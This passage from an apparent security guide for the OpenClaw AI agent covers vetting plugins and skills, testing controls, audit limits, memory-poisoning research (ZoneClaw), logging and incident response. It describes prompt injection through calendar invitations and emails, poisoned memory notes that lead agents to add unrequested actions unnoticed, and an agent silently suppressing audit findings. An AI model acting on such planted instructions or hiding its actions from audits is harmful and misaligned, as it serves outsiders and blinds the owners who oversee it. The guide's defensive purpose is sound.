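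OpenClaw's simpler list of allowed plugins gives less protection. According to the copy of the plugin documentation in openskynet, a project based on OpenClaw, the list approves plugins by identifier, not by origin. A plugin in the agent's workspace can replace a built-in one with the same identifier. The install policy should therefore compare hashes as well as names.

Plugins and skills may also rely on other packages, called dependencies, which the operator never chose individually. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes an attack through Axios, a JavaScript package. An attacker stole the maintainer's publishing credentials and released a version that installed a remote-control program. This version reached computers running OpenClaw, whose owners had no reason to distrust Axios.

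A lockfile records the exact version of every dependency, ideally with a hash, so that later installations use the same files. Operators with a lockfile from before the attack would have kept the safe version of Axios, if their installer followed it. Those who created or updated one during the attack could have recorded the malicious version. *Skills registry threat models* also describes a lockfile for skills that records a skill's name but not a hash of its contents, so it cannot detect altered files.

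Locking has a cost, because it also holds back security fixes. Someone has to review and install those fixes deliberately.

### A calendar skill that asks for shell access

Suppose an owner wants an agent to find free afternoons and comes across a calendar skill that requests shell access. The skill might have a legitimate need for it, such as running a small calendar program, and Xiong and Zhang found signs of command execution in 58% of the skills they could read. But the malicious skills Koi found included 17 advertised as working with Google services such as Gmail and Calendar.

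The owner first checks whether the skill is necessary. For example, if the agent already has a tool for reading the calendar, two sentences of instructions may be enough, in which case there is no skill to vet.

If the agent has no such tool, the owner checks the publisher and then reads why the skill needs the shell. If the instructions include downloading a helper from a file-sharing site, the owner should reject the skill without running the helper, even in a trial, because a calendar service does not need an unknown program from an unrelated site.

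Even if the skill instead runs a well-known calendar program and the owner finds nothing wrong in the skill's files, granting shell access is not worth the risk. OpenClaw does not limit shell access to one skill, so any other skill the agent loads could use it too. A stranger could also send a calendar invitation containing a prompt injection, and the agent could then run commands for the stranger.

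The owner can avoid this by having a programmer wrap the calendar program in a tool that accepts only a start date and an end date and returns only free times. The owner pins the skill and the calendar program to exact versions, then tests them in a sandbox with an invented calendar and no network access except to the calendar service. If the test goes well, the owner gives the agent a read-only calendar token and no shell access. If an update requests shell access again, or permission to change events, the owner repeats the whole review before installing it.

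## Checking the setup, monitoring it and recovering

A missing control can go unnoticed. For example, an agent answers mail just as well with its sandbox off. Before connecting real accounts, a reviewer can test each control by attempting a harmless action that the control should block.

### An acceptance test

The reviewer needs test accounts, some invented files and a web address that the operator controls.

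| Control | Harmless check | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway login | Connect from a new device without a token | The gateway refuses the connection |
| Permitted senders | Send "hello" from an unapproved account | The sender gets a pairing code or no reply, and no run starts |
| Owner-only tools | Ask for a daily reminder from an approved account that is not the owner's | No scheduled job appears |
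| Tool policy | Ask an agent that may not delete files to delete an empty test file | The file remains |
| Approval | Request an action that needs approval while nobody can answer | The action does not run |
| Sandbox | Have a sandboxed command open a dummy file outside its shared folders | The command cannot open the file |
| Egress control | Have a sandboxed command contact the operator's address, which is not on the permitted list | The connection fails, and nothing reaches the address |
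| Token scope | Use the agent's read-only mail token to delete a test message | The mail service refuses |
| Credential broker | Run a task with a dummy secret, then search the transcript and logs for it | The search finds nothing |
| Memory | Have the agent summarise a test page with an invented fact, then start a new session | The memory that loads automatically does not contain the fact |
| Revocation | Revoke a test token, then use it again | The service rejects it |

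Most OpenClaw channels reply to an unknown sender with a pairing code, but its documentation lists a few workspace services where OpenClaw trusts every member by default. NVIDIA says that an agent in its NemoClaw receives a network error when it tries to reach a blocked address.

The reviewer repeats each refusal check with a permitted sender, tool and address to confirm that permitted requests succeed. Refusals alone don't show that the access controls work, because a crashed agent doesn't respond to strangers either.

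The reviewer also has to find out what stopped the action. A model may decline a request that the policy would have allowed, and a differently worded request might then succeed. OpenClaw's *Audit records* describes an activity ledger that can mark a tool call as "blocked" by policy. If OpenClaw removed the tool before the model could call it, there is no call for the ledger to record, so OpenClaw has a separate command to inspect and test the tool policy.

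Passing a check proves only that the control worked in that case. An agent blocked from deleting a file with one command might still delete it with another, as the flaws in OpenClaw's command lists showed. The operator should repeat the whole test after each update or change of settings, because either can undo a control.

### What the built-in audit covers

OpenClaw's audit command looks for risky settings and file permissions. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists more than 100 kinds of finding, including a gateway password shorter than 24 characters and a state folder that syncs to a cloud drive. The command also warns when an agent cannot use the file-writing tools but can still change files through the shell.

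The plain audit reads only settings and files. A deeper version also contacts the running gateway and scans the code of plugins and skills. An optional repair mode closes open group chats to unlisted senders and tightens file permissions. The repair mode does not replace passwords or keys, disable tools, change the gateway's network exposure or remove plugins, according to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*.

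A security audit finding does not always mean that something is wrong. For example, OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* describes the warning about unrestricted commands as a comment on the general setup, not proof of a mistake.

A clean result is also limited evidence, for several reasons:

- **Incomplete scans:** the deep scan reads at most 500 source files per plugin or skill and skips files larger than 1 MiB. It warns when it reaches its limit.
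- **Hidden findings:** an operator can suppress a finding. The audit then displays a permanent notice that suppressions exist, but an agent with unrestricted shell access could add one without asking anybody.
- **Outside services:** the published catalogue lists no check of how much a mail token permits, or whether a note in memory is true.
- **Flaws in the code:** safe settings did not protect OpenShell users from Claw Chain, because the mistakes were in OpenClaw itself.

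The audit is therefore most useful for noticing that a setting has changed. The acceptance test provides better evidence that a control works.

### How one bad instruction lasts

Even an agent that passes every test can later save something harmful. Suppose the plumbing firm's agent reads an email falsely saying that the firm's parts supplier has moved to a new website, and saves the claim as a note. Wang and colleagues point out that such a note can keep influencing the agent long after its source has disappeared. In a case study in *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a false rule in OpenClaw's memory file still affected the agent after the session that introduced it had ended.

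A scheduled job stores its own instruction and runs without a new message, so deleting the email or conversation it came from does not stop it. A reviewer has to read both the list of scheduled jobs and the file of things to check at each heartbeat, because when Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a job and sometimes edited that file.

A saved approval removes a check from later sessions. OpenClaw made an early mistake of approving a wrapper instead of the program inside it. OSV's *CVE-2026-41380* (2026) describes another form of this mistake, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.3.28. Approvals saved before such a fix are worth reviewing.

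### Measurements of memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means planting a false or hostile claim in an agent's memory so that it affects later work. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) first measured how much a remembered claim influences an agent when nobody is attacking. They put a harmless writing habit into an OpenClaw agent's memory. The habit was to add a short review of risks and assumptions to its documents.

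| What the agent had been told | Tasks in which it followed the habit |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the habit | 0 of 30 |
| The habit, in memory | 14 of 30 |
| The habit, and a note in memory against unrequested additions | 4 of 30 |
| The habit, and a user's instruction that overrode it | 0 of 30 |

A direct instruction worked, but the user had to know about the habit in order to forbid it.

The researchers then simulated attacks that each spanned two sessions. In the first, the agent came across an outsider's claim during legitimate work. In the second, it did an ordinary task with the same memory and no further contact with the outsider. Across four scenarios and four models, the attack succeeded in 372 of 480 trials (78%). In two of the scenarios, success meant the agent added an action the user had not requested. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent still completed the user's task every time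 this happened, so the user would have had little reason to investigate.

ZoneClaw, the researchers' defence, lets an agent remember an outsider's claim without acting on it. It would handle the false email about the supplier as follows.

1. An observer process reads the email and records the claim, with its source, in a low-trust zone. This process cannot take any outward action.
2. A gatekeeper process compares the claim with the owner's fixed policy and the notes that the agent already trusts. Nothing there supports the claim, so the gatekeeper leaves it where it is.
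3. When the owner orders parts, the planning and executing processes read only the policy and the trusted notes. The order goes to the old website.

If the supplier really has moved, the order fails until the owner confirms the new address. Requiring confirmation is acceptable for ordering parts, but it could be a nuisance for an agent that has to learn many new facts from outsiders.

With ZoneClaw, attacks succeeded in 6 of 480 trials (1%), and the agent completed the user's task in 458 (95%). The researchers adapted four other defences for comparison, and each let many attacks succeed or prevented useful work in at least one scenario.

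None of the 30 attacks designed with the defence in mind succeeded, but the true success rate could still be up to about 10%. The same team wrote both the attacks and the defence. The team's prototype separates the four processes with prompts and tool rules rather than operating-system barriers, so the results do not show what would happen if an intruder ran code on the machine. Ma and colleagues also describe OpenClaw's memory files as having no trust labels, so their baseline may not reflect the origin checks that OpenClaw had documented by September.

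### Protecting memory, schedules and approvals

**Recorded origin.** OpenClaw labels each indexed piece of memory as coming from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system. It stores the label separately from the text, so nothing written in the memory can change its label. The "dreaming" process, which consolidates long-term memory, uses these labels to leave out untrusted material.

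Labels work only if they follow the content. In July, according to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, the agent's summary of a web page was given the same status as the person who had asked for it, so a stranger's claim could be treated as the owner's. By September, OpenClaw also tracked the origin of content within a single turn.

**Restricted writes.** Origin labels do not stop a tool with file access from editing memory directly. OpenClaw treats any program that can edit the memory files as already in control of the workspace. The operator can run the agent's commands in a sandbox where these files are read-only, and leave routine memory updates to the consolidation process. The agent then cannot save a note through the shell when someone asks it to remember something. The operator can also make the files that hold schedules and approvals read-only in the sandbox.

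**Review of changes.** Microsoft advises operators to check the agent's saved instructions regularly for unexpected rules and newly trusted sources. Comparing the files with last week's copy is easier than rereading them all. A diagnostic command in OpenClaw lists memory files excluded as untrusted, with the time and session of each file's last recorded change. The problem may have started before that session, so the reviewer should also check earlier ones.

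**Expiry.** Scheduled jobs, saved approvals and notes about temporary arrangements can each have an end date, which limits the harm from an entry that every review missed. Expiry needs to be tied to a specific date. NemoClaw's live network approvals instead last until the sandbox stops, which might take months for an always-on agent.

**Clean snapshots.** Microsoft explains that copying OpenClaw's workspace folder saves the agent's working state without its credentials, while copying the whole hidden folder saves the tokens too. The workspace copy can still contain a password that somebody wrote in a note. The operator should take a snapshot just after a successful acceptance test and store it where the agent cannot change it. The operator should also keep snapshots from several dates, because a bad note may be older than the latest one.

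OpenClaw can also remove memories that came from particular sessions and keep those sessions out of future memory. This does not cover every file the agent wrote or every remaining copy, so a search for the false claim should follow.

### What to log

An investigator needs to know who asked for an action, what the agent had read, which tool and credential it used, and what changed. No single record in OpenClaw contains all of this information.

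| Question | Where to look | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The sender's details in the transcript, and the ledger's identity records | Identity records are off by default, and a shared token does not identify a person |
| What had the agent read? | The tool results in the transcript | The exact context the model received |
| Which tool did it use? | The transcript and the ledger | The ledger omits the details of the request |
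| Which credential did it use? | The broker's log and the connected service's log | The service may record only the user's name |
| What changed? | The connected service's log and earlier copies of files | Changes that the service does not record |

The record of who asked for an action can also be wrong. GitLab describes a flaw in which OpenClaw stored messages sent from one session to another as if the user had written them. An investigator could have blamed the owner for an instruction that came from another agent.

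The ledger keeps records for 30 days, up to 100,000 rows. Each tool call normally produces two rows, so an agent that makes more than about 1,600 calls a day would lose some records before 30 days. Recording is also not guaranteed, and some messages bypass it. OpenClaw's *Audit history* warns that "absence of a row proves nothing" and recommends an outside system for anyone who needs a complete archive.

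Products other than OpenClaw have this problem too. Anthropic gives a similar warning about a network log for one of its Claude products, and tells administrators to also check the connected service's own log. Keeping a log on another machine also helps because an intruder who controls the gateway can alter logs stored on the same machine.

### What OpenClaw's files can reconstruct

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual Linux machine, performed one action at a time and compared the disk before and after each. They found that the transcripts contained each tool call with its details, result and time. When a user deleted a session, OpenClaw only renamed the transcript. Backup copies of the configuration showed roughly which settings had applied on a given date, and scheduled jobs had their own histories. A tool call that appeared in the logs but not in the transcript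 suggested that somebody had edited the transcript.

The researchers could not recover everything that had shaped the agent's decisions. The transcript recorded the agent's own edits to its memory files, but not direct edits by a person or another program. Some model providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, which may omit what influenced the answer. An instruction from the main agent to a temporary helper also appeared under the role "user", so an investigator had to trace its source through other records.

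When this version of OpenClaw started its logging, it deleted log files more than 24 hours old. Restarting the program could therefore destroy evidence, so an investigator should copy the logs first.

The study covered one early version of OpenClaw and examined only the disk, not the computer's memory or network traffic. OpenClaw 2.0 has since moved transcripts into a database, but its incident guide still points to the older files, so an investigator should check both the database and the files. The study's main advice still applies, which is to collect anything that shows which tools, permissions and notes the agent had at the time.

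### Logging and privacy

The records that help an investigator also expose private information about the agent's users. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* warns that stored session logs contain full conversation histories, which anyone with read access to the log folder can see. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, by late 2026 OpenClaw always masked recognisable secrets in logs and transcripts, but this does not hide other private details, such as a medical appointment or a complaint about a colleague.

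The ledger avoids most of this by leaving out message text, tool details and file names. It can show that the agent used a tool at 08:40, but not what the agent did with it. Message records are off by default. When an operator turns them on, OpenClaw replaces account names with codes, but anyone with access to the database also has the key and can use it to test whether a code belongs to a particular person.

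Keeping transcripts for a short time and the ledger for longer is a sensible trade-off for a home or small firm. However, a poisoned note may cause trouble only after the transcript that explains it has been deleted. Saving the source and date with each long-term note helps, because these can be kept longer than the transcript. If the operator suspects a compromise, routine deletion should stop until somebody has copied the evidence. People who share an agent should know what it records and who can read it.

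### After a suspected compromise

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* lists four stages: contain the problem, replace credentials, examine the records and collect evidence for a report. The order below adds steps for the connected services and a rebuild.

1. **Stop the agent.** The operator stops the gateway and any app that would restart it automatically. The agent can no longer act, but a thief with a copied token can. The mail service checks the token, not whether the agent is running.

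2. **Close access.** The operator limits the gateway to local connections, turns off remote access and disables risky chats. These settings keep outsiders away if the gateway starts again.

3. **Revoke and rotate credentials.** From a clean computer, the operator revokes the agent's access at each service, starting with accounts that can reset others. The gateway's own token and those of paired devices also need replacing. New credentials should not go onto the old machine, where an intruder could copy them too.

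4. **Copy the evidence.** Before anyone restarts OpenClaw, the operator copies its logs, transcripts, memory and settings to separate storage.

5. **Inspect schedules and consents.** The operator checks the agent and each connected account for OAuth consents, scheduled jobs, permanently approved tools and mail-forwarding rules that an intruder may have added. Revoking the agent's access does not remove another app that the intruder connected.

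6. **Rebuild.** The operator installs a current version on a clean system. Deleting the one suspicious file is not enough if the intruder could run commands, because other changes may be hard to find.

7. **Restore only checked state.** The operator reads the notes in a snapshot from before the incident and restores the ones that are still correct. It is safer to recreate schedules and approvals by hand. If nobody knows when the first bad note appeared, the operator should start with empty memory.

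Before reconnecting the accounts, the operator repeats the acceptance test and the deep audit.

### A timeline for five accounts

Suppose an employee's agent holds credentials for mail, a repository, team chat, a calendar and a model provider. At 09:00 the employee notices a message that nobody asked the agent to send, and assumes an attacker has copied all five credentials.

The mail and calendar services issue one-hour access tokens and cannot cancel them early. Revoking the agent's access stops a thief from getting new tokens, but any token already stolen works until it expires. The other three services reject a revoked credential immediately.

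| Time | What the employee does | What the thief could still use |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Stops the gateway and closes access to it | All five accounts |
| 09:05 | Revokes access to mail | Mail until 10:05 at the latest, and the other four accounts |
| 09:10 | Revokes the repository token | Mail, chat, calendar and the model provider |
| 09:15 | Revokes the chat token | Mail, calendar and the model provider |
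| 09:20 | Revokes access to the calendar | Mail until 10:05, calendar until 10:20, and the model provider |
| 09:25 | Deletes the model provider's key | Mail until 10:05, calendar until 10:20 |
| 09:30 | Copies the evidence and starts checking schedules and consents | Mail until 10:05, calendar until 10:20 |
| 10:20 | Confirms that all five services reject the old credentials | None of the five stolen credentials |
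| 10:30 | Checks mail and calendar again for late changes, then starts the rebuild | Only access the thief set up separately and the employee has missed |

The thief could keep using the calendar for up to 80 minutes after the agent stopped. If the employee had stopped the agent and done nothing else, a chat token with no expiry date could have kept working indefinitely.

The second check at 10:30 matters because the thief could have added a forwarding rule or invited an outsider to a meeting after the first check. If the mail service lets the employee suspend the whole account, suspending it at 09:05 might end the thief's access sooner, but the employee would also be unable to use their mail for the morning.
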